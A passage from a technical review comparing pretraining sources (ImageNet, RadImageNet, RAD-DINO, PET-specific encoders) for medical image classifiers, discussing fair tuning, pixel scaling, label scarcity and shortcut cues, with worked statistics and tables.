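This can't explain RAD-DINO's lead over DINOv2, because both comparisons used VinDr-CXR, and the children's images were also new to RAD-DINO. But much of the case for radiographs rests on VinDr-CXR, so any peculiarity of that dataset would matter. Pérez-García and colleagues used it to compare versions of RAD-DINO, and Ilse and colleagues suggest that the published weights may suit it unusually well. On the Mayo Clinic's images, which were new to both encoders, the published RAD-DINO scored 49.6, slightly below the published MedImageInsight's 50.3.

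The hospital can avoid the problem by comparing encoders on its own radiographs, which are unlikely to be in any encoder's pretraining set unless the hospital has released them publicly.

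## Whether the gain survives equal tuning

A hospital that compares starting weights on its own radiographs also has to choose training settings, and that choice can change which weights perform best. In the thyroid experiment by Juodelyte and colleagues, RadImageNet performed better with one group of settings and ImageNet with another, on the same images. Published comparisons differ in their settings and in how they combine the results of many runs into one number.

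### The average setting and the best setting

Suppose a team trains from each set of weights with the same four settings and gets these invented AUROCs.

| Setting | ImageNet | RadImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Best | 0.92 | 0.91 |

RadImageNet scores about 7 points higher on average, but the best single model was pretrained on ImageNet. The average reflects how well each set of weights holds up under poor settings, which matters to a team that can do only one or two training runs. The best result is more relevant to a hospital that plans to tune one classifier and use it.

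Mei and colleagues averaged results over 24 settings. They trained all layers, which worked best for them, in only eight of those settings, so two-thirds of each average comes from weaker approaches.

ImageNet's results also varied more on all eight tasks. For pneumonia, RadImageNet has the higher mean, but one standard deviation above the mean is 0.88 for ImageNet and 0.87 for RadImageNet. By this measure, ImageNet matches or beats RadImageNet on six of the eight tasks. This is only a rough guide to the best runs, but it shows that we can't tell from the published averages which weights give the better model after tuning.

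Reporting the best of many test results overstates a model's performance. If 24 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.90 and their test results have random errors of 2 points, the highest result will be about 0.94 on average, by luck alone. A team should therefore choose the setting on validation images and report that model's result on separate test images.

### Learning rate and number of epochs

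A learning rate that is too high can undo the pretraining, while one that is too low may leave the network far from a good solution when training ends. The main comparisons used very different training settings.

| Study | Learning rate | Epochs | Image width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 0.0001 to 0.01 | 30 | 256 |
| Juodelyte and colleagues (2023) | 0.00001 | Up to 200 | 96 to 256 |
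| Okazaki and colleagues, first experiment | 0.000005 and 0.00001 | – | 224 |
| Frees and colleagues | 0.0001, then 0.0005 and 0.001 | 5, then 30 | 256 |
| Kršul and colleagues | 0.0001 | 10 to 100 | 300 |

Using one learning rate for both sets of weights favours whichever set that rate suits better. The thyroid experiment changed both the learning rate and the number of epochs, so it doesn't show which change reversed the result.

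Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) provide separate evidence in *Source Matters* that the number of epochs matters. They fine-tuned networks on chest radiographs and CT at a learning rate of 0.00001, and stopped each run once 30 epochs had passed without improvement. RadImageNet networks trained for 141 epochs on average and ImageNet networks for 72. At that learning rate, a fixed limit of 30 epochs would have cut both short, and the RadImageNet networks probably by more.

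### Freezing and image size

Freezing the encoder tends to favour RadImageNet, as it did on the four small tasks in *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss*. Frees and colleagues also found a RadImageNet lead on knee ligament tears, using a frozen ResNet50 and a simple last layer. The validation AUROC was 0.867 with RadImageNet weights and 0.783 with ImageNet weights. Training all layers raised the RadImageNet result to 0.983, a larger change than the gap between the two frozen encoders. In later tests with ResNet50, Frees and colleagues did best by unfreezing the top three to five groups of layers, whereas Mei and colleagues did best by unfreezing all of them. The number of layers to unfreeze is therefore another setting to tune for each set of weights.

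Image size can also favour either ImageNet or RadImageNet weights. Mei and colleagues pretrained all four RadImageNet networks on 224-pixel images, whereas the standard ImageNet version of InceptionV3 takes 299-pixel images. Kršul and colleagues trained every network at 300 pixels, so their images were almost the same size as those used to pretrain the ImageNet InceptionV3 but a third wider than those used for the RadImageNet version. Juodelyte and colleagues shrank their chest radiographs and knee MRI to 112 pixels, a quarter as many pixels as in a 224-pixel image. None of these studies isolated the effect of image size on the gap between ImageNet and RadImageNet.

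### Pixel scaling

Image files usually store each pixel's brightness as a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a program rescales these numbers before they enter the network. Developers normally use the same scale as in pretraining, because the network's filters were trained on numbers in that range.

It is unclear which scale that is for RadImageNet. The GitHub user ana-sousa12, in *Strange running_var Values in RadImageNet Pre-trained Weights PyTorch*, quoted a different formula from the RadImageNet code for each programming library:

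PyTorch: (pixel − 127.5) × 2 / 255

TensorFlow: pixel / 255

Later studies mostly used a third formula, which subtracts the average brightness of ImageNet's photographs and divides by their standard deviation:

(pixel / 255 − ImageNet mean) / ImageNet standard deviation

Kršul and colleagues used ImageNet's statistics with every set of starting weights. Juodelyte and colleagues also used these statistics, as did Frees and colleagues. Lab-Rasool tells users of *RadImageNet Pre-trained Models*, its unofficial copy of the PyTorch weights, to use them too. The table shows the values each formula produces for three shades of grey. ImageNet's statistics differ by colour channel, so a grey pixel gets a slightly different value in each channel.

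| Scaling | Black (0) | Mid-grey (128) | White (255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet code, PyTorch | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| RadImageNet code, TensorFlow | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet statistics, red channel | −2.12 | 0.07 | 2.25 |
| ImageNet statistics, blue channel | −1.80 | 0.43 | 2.64 |

If the network was pretrained with the PyTorch formula, normalising with ImageNet's statistics makes the contrast between black and white about 2.2 times as strong as it was in pretraining. With the TensorFlow formula, the contrast is about 4.4 times as strong. But Juodelyte and colleagues say that Mei and colleagues used ImageNet normalisation, so the original comparison may have had no mismatch.

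A fully trained network can correct for much of a mismatch. ResNet50, DenseNet121 and InceptionV3 all contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel:

output = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so a change of scale largely cancels out. At test time, the layer instead uses running averages of both, stored during training. A frozen encoder may still hold the averages from pretraining, in which case the mismatch remains.

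ana-sousa12 found stored variances between about 15 and 56,296 in one late layer of the PyTorch DenseNet121, and reported extreme outputs on some validation batches. Something similar may lie behind the DenseNet121 failures on brain MRI. In that experiment, the network's average validation F1 approached the other pretrained networks' after about nine epochs, yet the saved versions failed on the test images. Kršul and colleagues saved the version with the lowest validation loss. A few extreme outputs can raise the loss sharply even when most images are classified correctly, so the program may have kept an early, poor version.

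Scaling may explain RadImageNet's weaker results in the replications, but this has not been established. *Medical Foundation Model Features as Perceptual Loss* ranked the RadImageNet encoder last or nearly last for keeping its features stable when image intensity changed, although some of the other encoders cancel such changes before the image enters the network. But the RadImageNet ResNet50 reached an F1 of 97.4% on brain MRI scaled with ImageNet's statistics, so any mismatch did little harm there. A direct test would train from the same weights with each scaling formula and change nothing else.

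### The dental study in three stages

Okazaki and colleagues measured the gap before and after tuning on both of their dental tasks, which were to detect extra teeth and to identify a patient's sex. The first task included 200 children aged 6 to 9, half of whom had an extra tooth, and the second included 400 patients aged 5 to 24, half of whom were female.

The first experiment followed the original RadImageNet method, and the group counted 48 settings in total. In the second, they unfroze the top ten layers of every network and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each network and set of weights.

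The third experiment kept those settings and added copies of the training and validation images with contrast altered by contrast-limited adaptive histogram equalisation. This method divides an image into small areas and spreads out the brightness values within each, limiting the increase in contrast to avoid amplifying noise too much. The table gives AUROCs in points.

| Stage | Extra teeth, RadImageNet | Extra teeth, ImageNet | Sex, RadImageNet | Sex, ImageNet |
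|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all settings | 68 | 74 | 76 | 75 |
| After tuning, mean of four networks | 88.3 | 89.5 | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| After tuning, best network | 92 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| With altered contrast, best network | 90 | 92 | 95 | 96 |

In the task of classifying extra teeth, ImageNet's lead shrank from 6.5 points to little more than 1 after tuning. In the task of classifying sex, RadImageNet's average lead grew from 0.7 to 2 points, but the best network still used ImageNet weights. Tuning raised the averages by 15 to 20 points, far more than the difference between the two sets of weights at any stage.

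Changing the contrast did not significantly change the AUROCs for detecting extra teeth, and the best network pretrained on ImageNet stayed 2 points ahead. For predicting sex, the effect depended on the network, and DenseNet121 improved when it was pretrained on ImageNet.

Which model is best depends on the measure. In the first experiment, the ImageNet model with the highest AUROC on extra teeth detected 93.3% of them, compared with 74.7% for the RadImageNet model, but its accuracy was lower (71.3% against 74.7%) because it produced more false positives. Much of this difference could come from the decision threshold.

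The dental study's 15% test set contains only 30 of the children's radiographs, so a 2-point difference is well within chance. The first experiment also guided the tuning in the second, which used the same patients, so the tuned scores may be somewhat too high for both sets of weights. Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues also tuned separately for each source dataset, and ImageNet did better on nine of their 11 tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that RadImageNet's original advantage doesn't generally persist when both sets of weights are tuned comparably, though it may on particular tasks.

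### The breast and knee study

Frees and colleagues combined a broad search with formal tests. The study began as a Stanford course paper, *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures*. Limited computing power restricted the search to 176 runs of five epochs each. The runs covered breast lesions and knee ligament tears, both sets of weights, two networks, and 22 combinations of final layers and learning-rate schedule. The encoder stayed frozen throughout.

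Runs that share a task or a network tend to have similar results, so the 176 AUROCs are not independent measurements. The group used a mixed-effects model, which gives each task, network and type of final layer its own offset. In simplified form:

AUROC = a + b × R + task offset + network offset + final-layer offset + remaining error

R is 1 for RadImageNet weights and 0 for ImageNet weights, so b is the average effect of switching to RadImageNet. The estimate of b was 1.6 points in RadImageNet's favour, with a P value of .054 and an approximate 95% interval from 0 to 3.2.

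In a second model, a single linear last layer scored an estimated 31 points lower than a set of convolutional final layers, at about 0.52, which is hardly better than guessing. But in separate baseline runs, frozen ResNet50s with a linear layer reached validation AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87. The linear layers in the search had probably barely begun to learn after five epochs, so the search results partly reflect how quickly each setup learns.

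For the final networks, trained for 30 epochs, DeLong's test gave P values of .017 for ImageNet's 3.8-point lead on ligament tears and .048 for its 7.5-point lead on breast lesions. The group also used McNemar's test, which looks only at images that one network classifies correctly and the other doesn't. If b and c are the two counts of such images, the statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

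The counts can be worked out from the published accuracies and test statistics.

| Task | Test images | Only ImageNet correct | Only RadImageNet correct | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ligament tears | 103 | 15 | 1 | .001 |
| Breast lesions | 78 | 7 | 3 | .34 |

ImageNet's higher accuracy on breast lesions comes from just four more correctly classified images. The ligament result is much clearer, but both tests compare only one trained network from each pretraining dataset, so they can't show whether ImageNet would do better again if the group retrained both networks.

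The RadImageNet networks may also have needed different training. Their AUROCs on the training images were only 0.930 for breast lesions and 0.962 for ligaments, compared with 0.998 and nearly 1 for the ImageNet networks. Overfitting can't explain lower scores on the training images. More epochs, a higher learning rate or different pixel scaling might have helped, although the group found that RadImageNet's results on ligaments levelled off across a variety of architectures.

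### Repeated seeds, separate patients and paired tests

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting values of the new last layer and the order of the images. Kršul and colleagues used the same ten seeds for each set of weights and compared the results seed by seed with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs, the smallest two-sided P value this test can give is 2/2⁵, or .0625, even if one set of weights performs better on every seed. With ten pairs it is 2/2¹⁰, or about .002, which can remain significant after correction for several comparisons.

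Repeating the training with different random seeds doesn't help if the same patient appears in both the training and test sets, because the network may recognise that patient. The breast ultrasound dataset has 780 images from 600 women. *ProtoCAM* kept each woman's images together, but Frees and colleagues balanced their split only by diagnosis, so some women may appear in both sets.

Checking for duplicate files catches only some of the overlap between training and test images. When Kršul and colleagues shrank their brain MRI slices to 300 pixels, nine test images became identical to training images because neighbouring slices look so similar. They moved those nine to the training set, but other nearly identical slices may have remained in both sets, which could help explain F1 scores close to 99%.

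Comparing both networks on the same test patients makes the difference more precise. The uncertainty in a difference between two AUROCs, A₁ and A₂, is:

Var(A₁ − A₂) = Var(A₁) + Var(A₂) − 2 × Cov(A₁, A₂)

The covariance between the two AUROC estimates is positive when both classifiers tend to do poorly on the same patients. Suppose the hospital tests two classifiers on the same 400 radiographs, each from a different patient, half with pneumonia, and both have an AUROC near 0.90. If it ignored the pairing, the 95% interval for the difference would be about ±4.4 points. With a correlation of 0.6 between the estimates, a paired test would narrow it to about ±2.8, which is still too wide to detect a 1-point advantage.

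### A minimum fair comparison

For the hospital, a fair comparison of two sets of starting weights would need at least these steps:

1. Set aside test patients at the start, and keep all of a patient's images on the same side of every split.
2. Use the same network design and final layers for both sets of weights.
3. Give each set the same number of tuning runs, covering learning rate, freezing and pixel scaling, and choose the best setting separately for each on validation images.
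4. Train until the validation AUROC stops improving, with a limit high enough that slower learners can finish.
5. Retrain each chosen setup with the same ten seeds.
6. Test all the networks on the same patients, and report the average difference with an interval that reflects variation between patients and between seeds.

The average over all tuning runs is also worth reporting, because it shows how well each set of weights performs when the settings are not ideal. Three learning rates, two degrees of freezing and two pixel scalings make 12 tuning runs per set. Ten final runs per set bring the total for both sets to 44. The slowest network in the study by Kršul and colleagues took just under ten minutes per run on average, so the whole comparison would take about seven hours with similar hardware and dataset sizes.

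## Whether the amount of labelled data and the body part decide the gain

Supporters of medical pretraining usually expect it to help when labelled images are scarce and when the pretraining images resemble the target images. The original RadImageNet comparison can't show which condition matters, because three of its four small tasks also involved findings that RadImageNet has labels for. The comparison by Kršul and colleagues has the same problem, because RadiologyNET beat ImageNet only on chest CT, which was their smallest dataset, and CT is also RadiologyNET's main image type.

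An experiment can test the effect of the amount of labelled data by removing labels while keeping the task fixed, or the effect of resemblance between source and target by changing the source dataset while keeping the labels fixed. A source can resemble the target in image type, body part, or both. RadImageNet matches the hospital's chest radiographs in body part but not in image type, because its chest images are all CT.

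### Removing labels from the same task

In *Why does my medical AI look at pictures of birds?*, Jonske, Kim and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks without labels on ImageNet and on CT slices from the university hospital in Essen. One CT collection had 1.28 million slices, to match ImageNet's size, and the other had 12 million. They then trained the networks on five tasks, with four runs each.

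Two of the tasks, identifying the body region in a CT slice and classifying ImageNet's photographs, show the effect of scarce labels most directly. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy from pretraining on the matching source instead of the other, using the collections of equal size.

| Training on the target task | CT slices: gain from CT pretraining | Photographs: gain from ImageNet pretraining |
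|---|---|---|
| All weights, all labels | 0.44% (P = .54) | 0.79% (P = .23) |
| Last layer only, all labels | 2.07% (P = .025) | 42.92% (P < .001) |
| All weights, 1% of labels | 1.63% (P = .11) | 131.62% (P < .001) |

With all labels and all weights trainable, the choice of pretraining source made no significant difference on either task. With 1% of the labels, pretraining on the same type of image as the task more than doubled accuracy on photographs but added only 1.6% on CT. This may be partly because telling a head from a pelvis is much easier than sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Also, 1% of the CT labels is still about 12,800 slices, several times what the hospital has.

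Pretraining on CT helped only on CT. On brain MRI, the networks pretrained on CT did worse than those pretrained on ImageNet. Even on liver CT, they were slightly better at outlining the liver but no better at outlining its tumours. Jonske and colleagues recommend ImageNet when there aren't enough images of the target type for pretraining.

Napravnik (2025), in *Foundation Models for Transfer Learning Trained on the RadiologyNET Medical Dataset*, tested smaller training sets on diagnostic tasks. RadiologyNET has no expert labels, so a program sorted its images into 36 groups based on the images, the scanner's records and the written diagnoses. The networks then learned to predict each image's group. Napravnik trained all weights, chose the learning rate for each pretraining source on validation images, and repeated every run five times. These are the mean F1 scores, in percent, with the full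 training sets.

| Task | Network | Random weights | ImageNet | RadiologyNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, MRI | ResNet50 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| Brain tumours, MRI | MobileNetV3-Small | 95.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 |
| COVID-19, chest radiographs | ResNet18 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| COVID-19, chest radiographs | MobileNetV3-Large | 94.5 | 97.1 | 97.8 |
| Low bone density, wrist radiographs | DenseNet121 | 90.6 | 93.1 | 92.0 |
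| Low bone density, wrist radiographs | ResNet34 | 80.4 | 92.6 | 91.5 |

None of the differences between ImageNet and RadiologyNET was significant. ImageNet's clearest leads fit the expected pattern, since they were on wrist radiographs, which are rare in RadiologyNET. But on another task with little overlap with RadiologyNET, estimating a child's age from a hand radiograph, RadiologyNET had the smaller average error with one network (8.2 months against 9.4) and ImageNet with the other (9.1 against 9.3).

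Napravnik then cut the training sets for brain tumours and wrists to 50%, 25% and 5% of their full size. For brain tumours, 5% was 214 images. RadiologyNET did best relative to ImageNet on the smallest sets, and the differences shrank as the sets grew. *Lessons learned from RadiologyNET foundation models for transfer learning in medical radiology*, the article on these experiments, describes this as "some advantages in resource-limited settings".

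That advantage may not come from the shortage of labels. Napravnik also limited these runs to ten epochs, which favours weights that adapt quickly. The learning rates were those chosen for the full training sets, and they sometimes differed between pretraining sources. For ResNet50 on brain tumours, RadiologyNET's rate was ten times ImageNet's, so the ImageNet network's weights could change much less in ten epochs on 214 images. For DenseNet121 on wrists, the ImageNet network had the higher rate. The other two networks used the same rate for both sources, so their results are a fairer test.

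Having few labels doesn't by itself make radiology pretraining the better choice. Pretraining on ImageNet gave better results than pretraining on RadImageNet on most of the small, separately tuned tasks that Juodelyte, Ferrante and colleagues tested.

### Matching the image type but not the body part

*Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* tested whether pretraining on chest radiographs helps with radiographs of teeth. The researchers used 5,300 images of single teeth from 3,243 patients at two clinics in Bangladesh. Each tooth was healthy, decayed or crowned, or had a root canal filling. Many patients had images of several teeth, so the researchers split the images into five folds and kept each patient's images in one fold.

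DenseNet121 had a mean F1 score over the four classes of 97.9% when training started from ImageNet weights and 93.7% when it started from weights pretrained on chest radiographs. Accuracy was 98.6% and 95.6% respectively, or roughly 77 and 234 errors over the whole dataset. The intervals for the two F1 scores are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The training method may have widened the gap. The researchers trained a new last layer for three epochs, then unfroze only the network's last block for at most 15 epochs. Most of the network therefore kept the filters it had learned from chest images, which full fine-tuning might have adapted. The researchers also scaled the images differently for each network, following the convention for its weights. Still, each fold left about 3,600 images for training, more than the hospital has, and under these conditions a shared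 image type did not make up for the different body part.

The researchers also trained on one clinic's X-rays and tested on the other's. The F1 score fell by an average of 0.8 points. The result for decayed teeth was less certain, as a network trained at the smaller clinic found 88% of them at the larger one, with an interval of about 15 points either way. Both clinics used the same X-ray equipment, so the experiment tested a change of patients more than a change of images. It used only ImageNet weights, so it can't show whether chest pretraining would have made the classifier more or less reliable at a new clinic.

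*Utility of Same-Modality, Cross-Domain Transfer Learning for Malignant Bone Tumor Detection* (2025) also used pretraining on chest radiographs, to find bone tumours in the knee. It compared this only with random initial weights, so it doesn't show whether pretraining on photographs would have worked as well.

### Bone tumours at four centres

RadImageNet offers the opposite combination for bone tumours, with no radiographs but with MRI images of many of the places where these tumours occur. *Medical image pretraining-based transfer learning for generalizable and robust diagnosis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RadImageNet with ImageNet on radiographs from 2,338 patients at four centres. The task was to separate benign tumours from malignant and intermediate ones, and tissue examination had confirmed every diagnosis.

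One centre supplied 471 patients, with one radiograph each, and the group split them into 282 for training, 94 for validation and 95 for testing. The other three centres supplied 1,867 patients for an external test. Before training, the group cropped each radiograph to a box around the tumour, so the networks had to classify tumours but not find them. These are the AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| Network | Starting weights | Internal test, 95 patients | External test, 1,867 patients |
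|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | RadImageNet | 0.785 (0.686–0.884) | 0.738 (0.714–0.762) |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.723 (0.612–0.834) | 0.669 (0.639–0.699) |
| InceptionV3 | RadImageNet | 0.774 (0.678–0.870) | 0.703 (0.674–0.732) |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.724 (0.622–0.826) | 0.677 (0.647–0.708) |

The confidence intervals on the internal test overlap too much to show whether RadImageNet helped. On the far larger external test, RadImageNet led by 6.9 points with ResNet50 (P < .001) and 2.6 points with InceptionV3 (P = .026). The external patients also differed considerably from those used in training. Of their tumours, 77% were benign, compared with 37% in the training set, and their images had higher contrast. This is the strongest result for RadImageNet on radiographs, and it comes from a training set much smaller than the hospital's.

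RadImageNet also performed best when the group shifted the box around each tumour by up to 30% in each direction, 50 times per patient. This matters because a radiologist won't always draw the box in the same place.

The training settings make the comparison less certain. Li and colleagues' program lowered the learning rate when progress stalled, but it started both sets of weights at 0.004, 40 times the rate Mei and colleagues suggest for training all layers. Li and colleagues also scaled pixels to between 0 and 1, which isn't the usual scaling for ImageNet weights. In the original comparison, RadImageNet's results varied less between good and poor settings, so some of its lead here may come from settings that suited the ImageNet weights badly. The P values also compare single trained networks, not repeated runs.

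The RadImageNet network had a higher AUROC but did not miss fewer dangerous tumours. In the external test, the two ResNet50s gave approximately these results at the threshold the group chose on the training images.

| ResNet50 starting weights | Malignant or intermediate tumours flagged, of 435 | Benign tumours flagged, of 1,432 |
|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 249 (57%) | 361 (25%) |
| ImageNet | 264 (61%) | 417 (29%) |

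The RadImageNet network gave 56 fewer false alarms but missed 15 more tumours that needed attention. A lower threshold could reverse the difference in missed tumours, but a new hospital would need its own labelled cases to choose that threshold. The network also misclassified 62% of giant cell tumours in the external test, but none in the internal test. Among the smallest quarter of tumours, it missed 78 of the 132 that were malignant or intermediate.

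In another bone study, Kršul's group trained on fracture radiographs, with about ten times as many images, and ImageNet did better with every network. This fits the idea that RadImageNet helps most when labels are scarce, though the task and settings also changed. *Deep Learning Radiomics Model Based on Computed Tomography Image* reports a much larger lead for RadImageNet in classifying spinal fractures on CT, with an external AUROC of 0.773 against 0.633. But the researchers paired each set of features with a different classifier. The ImageNet version reached 0.996 on the training data, so overfitting by its classifier could explain much of the gap.

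### The effect on two radiologists

Li and colleagues also asked two specialists in bone and joint imaging to read the 95 internal test cases and 100 random external cases. Each specialist read them first alone and then, after a two-week break, with the RadImageNet ResNet50's predictions and heatmaps.

| Reader | Test cases | AUROC alone | AUROC with the model | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1, 10 years' experience | Internal | 0.683 | 0.665 | .52 |
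| Radiologist 1, 10 years' experience | External | 0.580 | 0.600 | .46 |
| Radiologist 2, 15 years' experience | Internal | 0.621 | 0.754 | .002 |
| Radiologist 2, 15 years' experience | External | 0.760 | 0.820 | .07 |

Only the more experienced radiologist clearly benefited, and only on the internal cases. With the model's help, that radiologist's AUROC on those cases was 0.754, below the model's own 0.785. The group suggests that the other radiologist may have found it hard to resolve disagreements with the model. With only two readers, many differences besides experience could explain the results. Neither radiologist used the ImageNet model, so the experiment doesn't show whether RadImageNet pretraining makes a classifier more useful to doctors.

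### Three encoders on PET scans

*DINOv2 for PET* varied the number of labels and the source dataset within the same task. It compared three small vision transformers with the same basic design, all pretrained without labels using versions of DINOv2.

| Encoder | Pretraining images | Number of images |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Photographs | 142 million |
| OmniRad | CT, MRI and ultrasound from RadImageNet | 1.35 million |
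| PET-DINOv2-2D | PET | 16,776 |

The PET images came from 4,194 scans. For each scan, the researchers made four flat views from different angles by keeping the brightest value along each line of sight through the body. Tumours usually take up a lot of tracer, so they tend to stand out, although a bright organ can hide a small tumour.

The researchers froze all three encoders and trained the same small classifier on top of each to tell normal scans from abnormal ones. The data came from 1,911 patients at three centres, none of whom appeared in the pretraining set, and 191 formed the test set. With 10% of the training labels, or about 170 patients, the PET encoder's AUROC was 5.5 points higher than that of the encoder pretrained on photographs. Its lead was also significant with 50% and 75% of the labels, but not with 25%. With all 1,720 training patients, the two were level.

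The task and test patients stayed the same, so this is better evidence than the original RadImageNet tasks provided that a matched source helps more when labels are scarce. The uneven result at 25% suggests either that the benefit doesn't fall steadily as labels are added or that chance still affects the individual comparisons.

OmniRad performed about as well as the photograph encoder throughout. Its pretraining images covered many of the same organs, but they were CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which mostly show anatomy, while PET shows where the tracer collects. The gain came from pretraining on PET rather than on medical images in general.

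The PET encoder had by far the smallest pretraining set, so size can't explain its lead. OmniRad was pretrained on about 100 times fewer images than the photograph encoder, so the radiology images might have come out ahead if the numbers had been equal. A larger pretraining set can outweigh a closer match to the target images. In an earlier comparison by Cherti and Jitsev, which Jonske and colleagues cite, pretraining on 14 million photographs beat pretraining on about 873,000 radiographs, even when the target images were radiographs.

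Other differences between the encoders remain. The PET encoder divided images into patches 16 pixels wide, while the others used patches of 14. It received the tracer values directly in one channel, while the others received a logarithm of them copied into three. Its pretraining images were also the same kind of flat view as those in the classification task.

A second task makes that last explanation less likely. The researchers trained a small network on each frozen encoder to outline tumours on individual PET slices that none of the encoders had seen in pretraining. The PET encoder beat each rival in all 30 comparisons, which spanned six amounts of training data and five splits. The P value below 10⁻⁸ overstates the certainty, because all 30 used the same ten test patients. Still, more labels didn't remove the PET encoder's advantage in this task, whereas they had in classification.

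The third task was to predict how soon head and neck cancer would return in 651 patients. The measure was the C-index, the chance that, of two comparable patients, the one who relapses earlier gets the higher predicted risk. Using images alone, the PET encoder scored 0.617, OmniRad 0.564 and the photograph encoder 0.558. Routine clinical information alone gave 0.623, and adding the PET features raised this to only 0.634. The PET encoder's pretraining set included this dataset, so the result is weaker evidence than those from the other two tasks.

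All of these gains come from frozen encoders. Fine-tuning might reduce them, as it did for RAD-DINO's lead over DINOv2 on children's radiographs.

### Image type, body part and number of labels

The table sorts the evidence by how well the pretraining images match the target and by roughly how many labelled images or scans were available for training. "Ahead" means medical pretraining did better than pretraining on photographs, and "level" means the two did about equally well. The hospital's 2,000 chest radiographs belong in the middle column, in the first row if the hospital starts from RAD-DINO and in the third if it starts from RadImageNet.

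| Match between source and target | Under 500 | 500 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same image type and body part | PET: ahead with a frozen encoder. Thyroid ultrasound: depends on settings | Chest radiographs: RAD-DINO ahead with a frozen encoder. PET: ahead with a frozen encoder at about 860 and 1,290 patients, level at 1,720. Brain MRI: level or behind | Chest radiographs: RAD-DINO ahead. CT body regions: level after full fine-tuning |
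| Same image type, different body part | No good evidence | Teeth: behind. Breast ultrasound: studies conflict | Bleeding on head CT: no clear difference |
| Different image type, related body part | Bone tumours: ahead in one study. PET from OmniRad: level | Fractures: behind. Children's pneumonia: about level | Pneumonia: slightly ahead, within the margin of error |
| Different image type and body part | Dental and skull radiographs: mixed | No good evidence | No good evidence |

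## Whether medical pretraining reduces reliance on misleading cues

A classifier can do well on test images without using any sign of the disease. If positive and negative images tend to come from different machines, wards or kinds of patient, those differences also predict the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the disease. Test images from the same source usually contain the same shortcuts, so testing on them can't show whether a classifier relies on shortcuts.

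### Equal scores, different evidence

Suppose one of the hospital's X-ray machines stamps a small tag on every image. Staff use that machine mainly for very sick patients, so the tag appears on 90% of the radiographs with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A classifier that responds only to the lungs has an AUROC of 0.90, and one that responds only to the tag has the same AUROC. In a random pair of images, one with pneumonia and one without, the tag classifier scores the pneumonia image higher 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and gives both images the same score 18% of the time. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90.

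| Tag in the test images | Classifier using the lungs | Classifier using the tag |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| On no images | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| On 10% of pneumonia images and 90% of the others | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, trained a similar pair of networks. They stamped symbols for five findings onto radiographs from MIMIC-CXR so that the symbols usually matched the labels. One ResNet50 learned to predict the labels, and the other learned to match each image to its written report. They then fine-tuned both on about 2,200 CheXpert radiographs without symbols, close to the number the hospital has.

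On clean test images, the two networks had mean AUROCs of 0.814 and 0.804. When the researchers put each finding's symbol on the images without that finding, the AUROC of the network trained on labels fell to 0.012, while the other's fell only to 0.648. Fine-tuning on clean images had not removed the label-trained network's reliance on the symbols.

In ordinary radiographs, the area outside the lungs also contains information about the label. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, fine-tuned a DenseNet121 from ImageNet weights on PadChest radiographs after blacking out a box containing the lungs. The network still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia, compared with 0.60 for a model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. This doesn't show which cues the network used, or whether it would have relied on them less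 if it had started from RadImageNet weights.

### Four kinds of cue

In 2023, Juodelyte and colleagues found that ImageNet weights gave higher AUROCs than RadImageNet weights on most of their tasks. A year later, in *Source Matters*, they compared how strongly networks pretrained on each dataset relied on shortcuts. They first sorted the possible cues into the Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy (MICCAT).

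| Level | Kind of cue | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Demographic | Sex, age, race |
| Patient | Anatomical | Differences in organs or in the form a disease takes |
| Environment | External | Tags, tubes and other hospital devices |
| Environment | Imaging | Noise, motion blur, brightness differences between machines |

The group separates demographic from anatomical cues because a demographic attribute is often a proxy for a visible feature. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, ethnicity may be a proxy for skin colour, and a developer who knows this can address skin colour directly.

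Real cues don't always fit one category. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used the taxonomy to study two makes of scanner in PadChest. They expected the scanners to differ in image noise, an imaging cue, but the images from one make also had an "R" marker in the corner, which is an external cue.

### Adding a cue and then reversing it

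Juodelyte and colleagues tested four cues:

- **Tag.** The group placed a small tag with letters towards the upper left of the image, far enough from the edge that rotating or shifting the image during training would not cut it off.
- **Smoothing.** Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from coarse to fine. The group removed the finest waves, which slightly blurs the image. Scanner software often does something similar to reduce noise.
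- **Noise.** An X-ray detector counts photons, and the count varies at random. If the expected count is N, the typical variation is √N, or 1/√N as a share of the count. The group simulated a beam of 20 million photons per pixel, which gives a variation of about 0.02% where nothing blocks the beam and more behind dense tissue.
- **Patient gender.** The group selected patients so that being female went with having the finding. They used gender as a stand-in for anatomical differences in general.

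The smoothing and noise were too faint to see. The training sets were deliberately small, and all smaller than the hospital's.

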